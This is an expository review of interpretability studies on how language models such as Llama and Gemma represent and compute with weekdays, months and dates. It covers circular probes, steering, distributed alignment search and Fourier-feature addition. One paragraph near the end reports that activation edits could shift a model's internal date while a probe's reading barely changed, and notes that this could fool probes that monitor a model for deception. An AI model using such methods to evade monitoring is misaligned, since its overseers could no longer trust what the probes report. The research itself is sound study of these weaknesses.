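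The output of a small model changed almost evenly between similar prompts, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues concluded that such prompts probably share a plateau. Sentences that differ only in the weekday are also similar, yet each day has its own plateau. This suggests that models separate the days more sharply than we might expect.

Some further evidence links plateaus with real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that their synthetic activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. Heimersheim and Mendel suggest in their *Interim research report* (2024) that plateaus may come from error correction, in which the model suppresses small disturbances. But Heimersheim is an author of all these studies, and Janiak and colleagues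 mention that the Gemma models are an exception. Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody fully understands what causes plateaus or how reliably low sensitivity identifies normal activations.

The figures in the table are evidence that the models treat the days as separate, but much weaker evidence that the arcs are abnormal. If the arcs were simply abnormal, sensitivity should be clearly higher there in every direction. In Llama, it is nearly four times higher along the ring but only about 10% higher in a random direction. In GPT-2 XL, it differs only along the ring. Later layers seem to sort activations by the nearest day, so movement along the ring matters most where it crosses the border between two days.

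### Clock time

If the arcs between weekdays have a meaning, they would most naturally represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", pairing each weekday with 22 different hours, and ran PCA on the activations at the weekday token. The first component varied with the hour, and the second and third contained the weekday ring. The main hour direction was 88 degrees from the weekday plane, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane.

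The small part inside the plane behaved as Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours shifting a day backwards and late hours shifting it forwards. But the shift was never more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring were evenly spaced and worked as a clock, each hour would take up 2.1 degrees and 11 p.m. would be 24 degrees from noon, about four times the largest shift. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of a similar size.

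Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the model uses position on the ring to represent the time of day. They took 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steered the weekday activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day and calculated the model's average predicted hour. If the ring represents time continuously, moving halfway to the next day should shift the prediction by 12 hours. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

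Changes of the same size had a clear effect when made along the average difference between late and early sentences, with the part along the ring removed. Pushing the activation towards "early" moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier, and pushing it towards "late" moved it 1.1 hours later. A random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours. The model therefore uses information about the time of day from the weekday token, but not the token's position on the ring. This is stronger evidence than the small size of the shifts along the ring, because a small shift could still have affected the prediction.

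### Doubt between two days

A model might also represent uncertainty as a point between two days, for example when a flight could leave on either Monday or Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences that favoured one of two days to different degrees, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 28 of Llama.

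As the sentence favoured the two days more equally, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring along one day's spoke. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while their angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed, going from 0.19 to 0.22 of the gap between neighbouring days. Once the sentence favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke and moved outwards again.

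An even blend of two weekday vectors would lie at the middle angle but inside the circle, at 0.62 of the radius for days two apart on a flat, evenly spaced circle. The average of all the activations can lie at this point even when no single activation does, because half of them may be near Monday and half near Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the two groups separately.

Five other ways of expressing doubt, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern for weekdays two or three days apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups were too close to separate cleanly. The result is therefore weakest for the most important pairs, since only neighbouring days have no other day on the arc between them.

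Wurgaft and colleagues also found that uncertainty has its own dimension. They gave Llama 3.1 70B additions of up to 20 days, which made its answers less certain. When they grouped the activations by the number of days added, each group formed its own circle, and together the circles resembled a curved cylinder. Steering around the first three circles kept the days in order, and the outputs were more uncertain for larger additions. In both studies, therefore, a change in uncertainty mostly moved activations off the ring rather than around it.

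### Weekdays in ordinary text

The arcs between weekdays might represent something other than time or doubt, so Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and analysed the other 32,799.

At first, the arcs did not look empty. Activations for the same day had a root-mean-square distance from their centroid of 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring centroids were 0.90 of the radius apart. To find out why, the researchers replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, which gave seven activations with the same preceding text. They then subtracted the average of the seven from each one.

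Subtracting the shifts that all seven days shared reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left the activations in seven separate clusters. Those shifts had accounted for about 87% of the variance. A text about business hours, for example, moves the whole ring but hardly rotates it. A rotation would have remained after the subtraction and blurred the clusters.

This is the best evidence that ordinary text leaves the arcs empty, because it does not depend on steering or on a theory about plateaus. However, the arcs are empty only on a ring that moves with the context. On one fixed ring, many ordinary activations lie between the days, so a researcher who reads the day from a fixed plane may get the wrong day. Phrases such as "late on Monday night" are also probably rare in the sample, so a small group of genuinely intermediate activations could go unnoticed.

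### How the two experiments reach different verdicts

Wurgaft and colleagues steered in layer 28 at the last token, where the model was about to answer. Gupta and colleagues steered in layer 2 at the weekday in the sentence. To see how much the remaining layers can matter, suppose an activation moves at a constant speed from Monday to Tuesday, and the log-odds of Tuesday over Monday (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) rise steadily. The table shows the probability of Tuesday when the log-odds rise from −2 to 2, and when later layers amplify that range to −10 to 10.

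| Position between Monday and Tuesday | Little amplification | Strong amplification |
|---|---|---|
| At Monday | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| A quarter of the way | 27% | 0.7% |
| Halfway | 50% | 50% |
| Three quarters of the way | 73% | 99.3% |
| At Tuesday | 88% | Over 99.9% |

The same continuous movement produces a gentle slope in one case and a step in the other. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found a similar effect in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and the jumps between them sharper with more layers between the intervention and the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding attention constant had little effect.

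Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the choice of prompts does not explain the disagreement. On the arithmetic questions that Wurgaft and colleagues used, steering the weekday token at layer 2 produced a stepwise change, while steering the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth one.

However, the early and late rings represent different days. For the question "What day is two days after Monday?", the early ring represents Monday and the late one Wednesday. For most of the model, the researchers could not compare the weekday token and the answer position at the same depth. Steering the weekday token worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but never from layer 22 onward, presumably because the model had moved the information elsewhere by then. Steering the answer position did not work before layer 18.

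The smooth change at layer 28 therefore shows that the last few layers turn a mixture of answers into a mixture of probabilities, but not that the model represents anything between two days. The steps at layer 2 show that later layers treat most positions as one day or another. The representation at layer 2 could still be continuous, since a continuous representation appears in both columns of the table. The results on clock time and natural text are stronger evidence, and they favour seven separate points in a circular order.

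### Concepts with values in between

Weekdays may be an unusually hard test of continuity, because the language has only seven names for them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing concepts that vary continuously, such as colour. They tested only one way of drawing the curve, and a different path between two days might pass through less sensitive regions.

Wurgaft and colleagues studied a continuous concept, though not in a language model. They trained a small network to predict the next video frame of a car rolling around in a valley. The car passes through every position, so the activations fill the curve between any two positions. When the researchers steered the activations along this curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Steering in a straight line produced blurred cars and sudden jumps.

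Calendar dates could provide a similar test in language models. Researchers could draw the curve without using the dates between mid-March and mid-April, then check whether the activations for those dates fall on it in the right order.

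## Does the model compute with the shape that a probe finds?

Even if a model's representations of the weekdays lie on a circle, the model may not use the circle to answer questions. Saying that a model represents the weekdays as a circle can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that a probe can read the day from the activations. A stronger claim is that moving an activation within the plane of the circle changes the model's answer. The strongest claim is that the model computes with the shape itself. For example, to find the day two days after Monday, it could rotate Monday's point by two sevenths of a circle. The same rotation would take Tuesday to Thursday and Sunday to Tuesday.

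The model could also recognise Monday's point and look up the answer in a memorised table of 49 entries. This would work with any arrangement of seven points that the model can tell apart. Adding noise in the plane, as Tiblias and colleagues did for dates, would cause mistakes with either method. An experiment has to distinguish a rotation from a lookup to support the third claim.

### Moving a day around its circle

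Engels and colleagues tested whether the circles affect the answers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their prompts had the form "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", with offsets of up to seven days or twelve months. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143.

They intervened at the token that names the day or month. At each layer, they reduced the activations to their first five principal components and fitted a circular probe. To turn Monday into Friday, they replaced the activation with

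x* = x̄ + B(c − p),

where x̄ is the average activation over all prompts, p is its position in the plane of the circle, c is the ideal position for Friday, and B converts a movement in the plane into a movement in activation space. Everything outside the plane is therefore set to its average, which stops the model from reading Monday from a second copy elsewhere in the activation. The new position also comes from a formula, not from a prompt about Friday, so it carries no other information about such prompts.

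The measure was the score (logit) of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a negative value means the intervention worked. In the early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last prompt token. For weekdays at layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer.

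Reducing the activations to five components makes it harder for a probe to fit a circle that the activations don't contain, but not much harder for weekdays. The seven weekday averages span only six dimensions once we subtract their mean. If all five components distinguish the days, a probe could account for about 83% of the variance even if the days are in random order on the target circle. For months, the figure is 45%.

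A second test mostly removes this worry. Engels and colleagues fitted the probe inside a plane they had found, without using the calendar, with a sparse autoencoder. A linear map of two dimensions cannot put scrambled days in order. Interventions in this plane gave an average difference of −2.01 at layer 8. They also had an effect at layer 6 (−2.32), where the original layer 8 probe had practically none (0.029).

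They then moved the activation to positions all over the plane at layer 5 of Mistral, up to twice the circle's radius from the centre. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle. A rotation would explain this, but so would a lookup. Suppose the model stores one direction for each day and chooses the day whose direction has the largest inner product with the activation. For a point at distance r and angle θ, the inner product with the direction of day j is

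r cos(θ − θⱼ).

At every distance from the centre, a point corresponds to the day with the nearest angle, so the plane divides into wedges. The interventions are therefore good evidence that the model reads the day from the circle, but they do not show how it adds two days.

### Distributed alignment search

The model can add the offset to the day only where it has both, so the last prompt token is the natural place to look. Researchers can use distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2023, to find which parts of that token's activation hold each quantity.

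The researcher begins with a hypothesis about the steps of the calculation, such as "take a starting month and an offset, then produce the resulting month". DAS then searches for a subspace that plays the role of one of these quantities. For example, the prompts might be "two months after April" and "six months after October". If a subspace holds only the starting month, copying its contents from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer December, two months after October. If the copy has no effect, the model will still answer June. If the copy carries over the whole result, the model will answer April, which is the answer to the second prompt.

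The copying step replaces the activation h₁ from the first prompt with

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁),

where h₂ is the activation from the second prompt and R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular and have length 1. Rᵀh gives an activation's k coordinates in the subspace, and R turns the difference back into a movement in activation space. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts R to make "December" as likely as possible, and does the same for thousands of other pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the model then gives the predicted answer.

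A probe is trained to find directions from which the month is easy to predict, while DAS is trained to find directions in which copying the month from another prompt changes the answer correctly. DAS does not assume any shape, so only a later analysis of the subspace can reveal a circle or a line.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS on Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that the model adds months as numbers rather than by moving around their circle. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same method for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

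They trained DAS separately for each task. The table shows the interchange accuracy at layer 18 of the last prompt token, before and after that layer's MLP. (For addition, the starting value and the offset are simply the two numbers.)

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
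| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The offset reaches the last token at about layer 15, and the starting month by layer 18. After the MLP, the accuracy for the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points while the result becomes available, which is good evidence that the MLP combines the month and the offset. Only about 70 weekday prompts met the requirement that the model answer correctly. Both the 3,584 training pairs and the 512 test pairs came from these, so the test pairs were new combinations of prompts already used in training. The accuracies therefore do not show how well the subspaces would work with other wording.

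Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle, with the same kind of probe that Engels and colleagues used. At the token for the starting month or day, they found a circle in all layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, well after the MLP had combined the inputs. On its own, this is weak evidence that layer 18 has no circle, because they searched only the first five principal components and a circle with little variance could lie outside them.

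Patching between tasks gives much stronger evidence. Feucht and colleagues copied the result subspace from month questions into addition prompts. When the source was "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14, even though the addition prompt contained other numbers. With the patch, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

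The clearest evidence comes from questions with the same answer but different sums. Two months after January and three months after December are both March, but a model that adds numbers gets 1 + 2 = 3 for the first and 12 + 3 = 15 for the second. After patching, the model gave different numbers for such sums, which it could not have done if layer 18 had already reduced the result to a month. Patching also revealed the correct sum in 63% of the month questions that the model answered incorrectly. For example, the model could compute 30 for twenty months after October but fail to convert that number to June.

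Patching also worked in the other direction. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into month questions made the model answer "February" about as often as it normally answers comparable questions correctly. Across the three cyclic tasks, the success rate at layer 18 was at least 40%. Feucht and colleagues did not train the subspaces to transfer between tasks, so the transfer is harder to attribute to the search.

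Feucht and colleagues suggest that the occasional extra 100 appears because the patch leaves the hundreds digit undetermined. The sums in the cyclic tasks are always small, so the model doesn't need to represent that digit.

### Errors at the end of the year

Llama 3.1 8B answered every month question correctly when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was larger. On a circle, four months after November should be no harder to find than four months after January. Questions with larger sums also tend to have larger offsets, which range up to 24 months, but the gap remains for offsets of up to 12 months, where the published totals imply accuracies of 100% and 67%.

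This suggests that the months have a beginning and an end in the calculation, although how hard it is to cross the end of the year depends on the model or the prompt. Engels and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B missed only one of 144 month questions, 78 of which crossed the end of the year. Their prompts were worded differently, and they counted the highest-scoring month as the answer even if another word scored higher. A model that does well on questions that cross the new year may just be better at converting 14 to February, so its performance does not prove that it rotates points on a circle either.

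### Numbers as positions on several circles

The sum itself has a circular code. Language models represent a number n partly by its position on several circles, each with its own period T:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

Researchers call these periodic patterns Fourier features. With T = 10, the angle gives the last digit, and with T = 2, it gives whether the number is odd or even. Larger periods help distinguish numbers with the same last digit. The table compares these circles with one of period 12, as a circle of months would have.

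| Period | Angle for 2 | Angle for 4 | Angle for 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 72° | 144° | 144° |
| 20 | 36° | 72° | 252° |
| 12 | 60° | 120° | 60° |

The number 14 is at the same point as 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10, and at the same point as 2, for February, on the calendar circle, which has period 12. We can therefore tell from the periods whether the model is working with decimal numbers or with months.

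Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts for every period up to 150. The best periods were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When they applied these probes at layer 18 to questions about months, weekdays and hours, the sums also lay on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10.

To add two numbers in such a code, a model has to add their angles. For a period of 10, 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°, which makes 504°, or 144° after a full turn. The coordinates of the new point follow from the identities

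cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B,

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

These require multiplication, which this model's MLP can do. For each neuron, the MLP calculates two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a function that mostly suppresses negative values, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The product determines how far the neuron moves the activation along a fixed direction.

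### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP whose directions lie largely in the DAS subspace for the result of an addition. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. They used the same method to find neurons for months, weekdays and hours, and all of these were among the 28 except one neuron for hours.

The neurons divide into groups with different periods. For example, a neuron that responds to every fifth sum also pushes the activation within the plane of the circle with period 5. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons tend to have one weighted sum that depends on the starting hour and another that depends on the offset. In one of these neurons, the first weighted sum is active when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second is active when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The pushes from the neurons in a group add up to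 a vector that points roughly to the correct angle, though no single neuron gives the answer.

The table shows accuracy when Feucht and colleagues set neurons to zero, for offsets within one cycle and for pairs of numbers from 1 to 100 in the addition task.

| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
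| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |

Removing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing thousands of others in the same MLP, so the effect does not come from zeroing neurons in general. But accuracy stayed well above chance without them, so other parts of the model can do some of the computation. Feucht and colleagues also suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, because most errors with only the 28 neurons were in additions of two large numbers.

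These results support the strongest of the three claims for the number circles. The neurons respond periodically to the inputs, and their outputs combine to produce the correct angle for the sum. At this step, Llama computes with circles that have the periods of decimal numbers rather than those of the calendar.

### Steering ten times as hard

Feucht and colleagues also steered the number circles directly. They calculated where a target sum should lie on each circle and moved the activation there. On average, the answers changed as expected. For example, steering a month question towards 6 usually produced "June". However, the researchers had to place the activation ten times as far from the centre of each circle as it normally lies.

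A push this large takes the activation far outside its normal range, so its effect is weaker evidence about how the model normally works than the effect of patching in a real activation. Steering worked for most targets in the prompt "Seven months after January" but largely failed in "Three months after January". Feucht and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the number circles at layer 18 do not fully determine the later computation.

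Part of the reason may be that the activations were moved along the probes' weights, which can differ from the directions in which the model stores the numbers. Much of the change may then have been in directions that later layers do not use.

The account is least complete for weekdays. January is naturally month 1, but a week can begin on Saturday, Sunday or Monday. The patching results fitted best if Monday was 5, while the steering results fitted best if Saturday was 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings after seeing the results and say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The damage from removing the 28 neurons does not depend on how the days are numbered, so it is better evidence that weekday questions use the addition mechanism.

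### How both results can be true

Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month at its own token, mostly before layer 15. Feucht and colleagues found the addition at the last prompt token in layer 18. If the task is to find the month six months after August, the circle can identify August at the month's token even if the model adds 6 and 8 at the last token. Moving the point on the circle from August to March would then change the sum from 14 to 9 and the answer from February to September. The answer would change in the same way if the model computed it by rotating the point.

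The calendar circle appears again at the last token in the later layers, after the addition. Layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues steered smoothly from one weekday to another, is one of these layers. Steering there can change which day the model is about to name without showing how the model computed that day.

Between the two stages, the model has to convert a position in the calendar to a number, and it cannot do this with a linear step alone if it uses only the circle. A linear readout of a point at angle θ has the form a cos(θ − φ), which rises and falls once a year, but the month's number switches between odd and even twelve times a year. The model must therefore either apply a nonlinear step before the readout, such as an MLP at the month token, or use other parts of the activation. Engels and colleagues set those other parts to their average in their experiments, but the MLPs after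 the intervention could still have made the conversion.

Each study examined only part of the process. Nobody has shown that Mistral 7B adds in base 10, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that their mechanism exists outside Llama 3.1 8B. They also did not work out how the model converts 14 to February and tested only questions that count forwards. The model might use the calendar circle differently for questions such as "How many months from July to September?"

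### Counting characters on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found a case in which a model does compute directly with a curved representation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains and whether the next word will fit.

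They found that the model adds up the token lengths and represents the total on a curve that bends through a few dimensions. Attention heads then compare this total with the line width by turning, or "twisting", the curve so that a total lines up with a somewhat larger line width.

A circle gives a simplified version of this step. Put a count c at the angle ωc and a line width w at the angle ωw, where ω is the angle for one character. If the head rotates the count by the angle for δ characters before taking the inner product, the result is

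cos(ω(w − c − δ)).

The head responds most strongly when exactly δ characters remain on the line. With δ = 8, this happens at a count of 72 on a line of 80 characters, and at a count of 52 on a line of 60. One rotation works for every width, so the model does not need a separate rule for each combination of count and width.

A single head of this kind responds identically when 5 or 11 characters remain, but several heads with different values of δ can together distinguish the two cases. The model then represents the remaining space, r, and the length of the next word, ℓ, along perpendicular directions. The word fits when ℓ ≤ r, so a straight line separates the cases where the model should continue from those where it should break the line.

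Here the computation depends on how the counts are arranged. If each count had its own unrelated direction, a head could learn any pairing of counts and widths. But many counts share a few dimensions, so one linear map has to handle them all, and it can compare them correctly only because neighbouring counts lie in order along the curve. Interventions supported this account, and some sequences of characters disrupted the count. The result covers one task in one model, but it shows that a language model can use the shape of a representation and not just the information in it.

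### Removing dates from a question about duration

In the preprint *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), of the company Bioscope AI, report the opposite result. They asked models questions of the form "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" and argue that the models do not use the directions in which probes find dates.

At layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, a circular probe predicted the day of the year with an R² of 0.98, but removing the probe's subspace lowered the model's accuracy on questions about durations by only 0.6 percentage points. Removing a different, four-dimensional subspace, learned with distributed alignment search (DAS), lowered accuracy from 42% to zero. This subspace was about 88 degrees from the probe's. The paper concludes that the model computes durations in directions that the probe misses entirely.

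Their best evidence that a probe can decode information the model doesn't use comes from another model, Pythia 1.4B. A probe could predict the day of the year from the untrained model with an R² of 0.956, compared with 0.998 at the end of training. An untrained model hasn't learned to calculate with dates, but its random token vectors are different for each month and number, so a probe can learn to tell them apart. A high probe score therefore need not reflect anything the model has learned to do.

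The angle between the two subspaces is not enough to show that they are unrelated. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average squared cosine of k/d, which gives a typical angle of 87.6 degrees for k = 4 and d = 2,304. The measured angle is what we would expect from two random subspaces, but the paper's comparisons show that removing a subspace can have an effect even when the angle is close to 90 degrees.

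| Four-dimensional subspace removed | Angle from the learned subspace | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Date probe | 87.9° | 0.6 |
| Random subspaces | 87.6° | 0.04 |
| Leading gradient directions | 85.3° | 6 |
| First four principal components | 86.7° | 18.5 |
| Learned subspace | 0° | 42 |

The principal components were only about one degree closer to the learned subspace than the probe was, but removing them did about 30 times as much damage. The angle to the learned subspace is therefore a poor predictor of how much damage removing a direction will do.

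### What can survive a removal

A small loss of accuracy after removing a subspace also does not prove that the model ignores it, because the model may have the same information elsewhere. For example, if we remove the calendar circle from the toy month vectors in the co-occurrence theory, the waves with two and three cycles per year remain, and together they still give all twelve months different positions. A model could therefore use the circle when it is available and still recognise every month without it.

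Engels and colleagues avoided this problem by setting everything outside the circle to its average. This tests whether the circle is sufficient. Removing the circle tests whether it is necessary, and a representation can easily be sufficient without being necessary.

It is also unclear where Fadnavis and colleagues removed the date probe's directions, because they describe the site only as the "pre-token position". If this is the last prompt token, the directions might not matter at layer 1 because little information about the dates has reached that token yet. Removing them from the date tokens would be a more direct test.

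### A subspace trained to do damage

To find the second subspace, Fadnavis and colleagues set the activation's coordinates in a subspace to zero and trained the subspace on how well the model then answered. The DAS of Geiger and of Feucht and colleagues would instead copy a date from one prompt to another and check for the new answer.

The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the training goal. In the main text and the published algorithm, training minimises the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, which would find directions the model doesn't need. But other passages describe a search for the most damaging directions. The final losses are negative, which is possible only if the sign was reversed, and the collapse in accuracy also fits a search for damaging directions.

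Such a search can find directions that disable the answer without containing the dates. The reported loss for four dimensions was about 105 after reversing the sign, so the model gave the right answer a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. If the model had lost only the dates and guessed evenly among 365 durations, the loss would have been 5.9. The model also no longer began any of its answers with a number, so we cannot tell from an accuracy of zero whether it could still calculate the duration.

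Random subspaces are a weak control for this kind of intervention. The learned subspace held about 19% of the activation's norm, compared with 4% for random subspaces and 3% for the probe's, so zeroing it removed more of the activation. Zeroing a large part of an activation can also push it outside its normal range. Setting that part to its average would have changed the activation less.

The damage was fairly specific, though. Removing the same four dimensions had no effect on accuracy in 160 simple arithmetic and counting prompts, and lowered it by 10 points in 80 prompts about taking some items away from a total. But the subspace may carry information about the type of question rather than the dates. The sparse autoencoder features in that layer closest to the subspace responded to forms of "to be", which Fadnavis and colleagues link to the wording of the questions.

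The same removal in three other models caused losses of 44 to 51 points. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one model, but the same training method could produce the same problem each time.

They also looked for attention heads that compare dates at fixed intervals, much as heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare counts. They describe that earlier study as being about dates, but it was about line lengths. The strongest heads had offsets of about 30 and 61 days, or one and two months, and removing the top ten lowered accuracy by 17.2 points. But the strength of a head's pattern had almost no correlation (0.035) with a separate estimate of how much the head affected the answer. The pattern may therefore be real but not the main way the model calculates durations.

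Fadnavis and colleagues constructed changes to the activations that moved their estimate of the model's internal date by 71 days while the probe's error stayed below 6 days. They conclude that someone who can edit activations can mislead a probe that monitors a model for deception or dangerous knowledge. In ordinary use, a probe can still be a reliable indicator even if it reads something the model doesn't use to compute its answer, as long as what it reads and what the model uses continue to change together.

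The original form of DAS would test the claim about durations more directly. A researcher could learn a subspace for the second date, copy its contents from a prompt about July 2nd into the prompt about June 22nd, and check whether the answer changes from 99 to 109. Getting 109 would show that the intervention did more than break the original answer.
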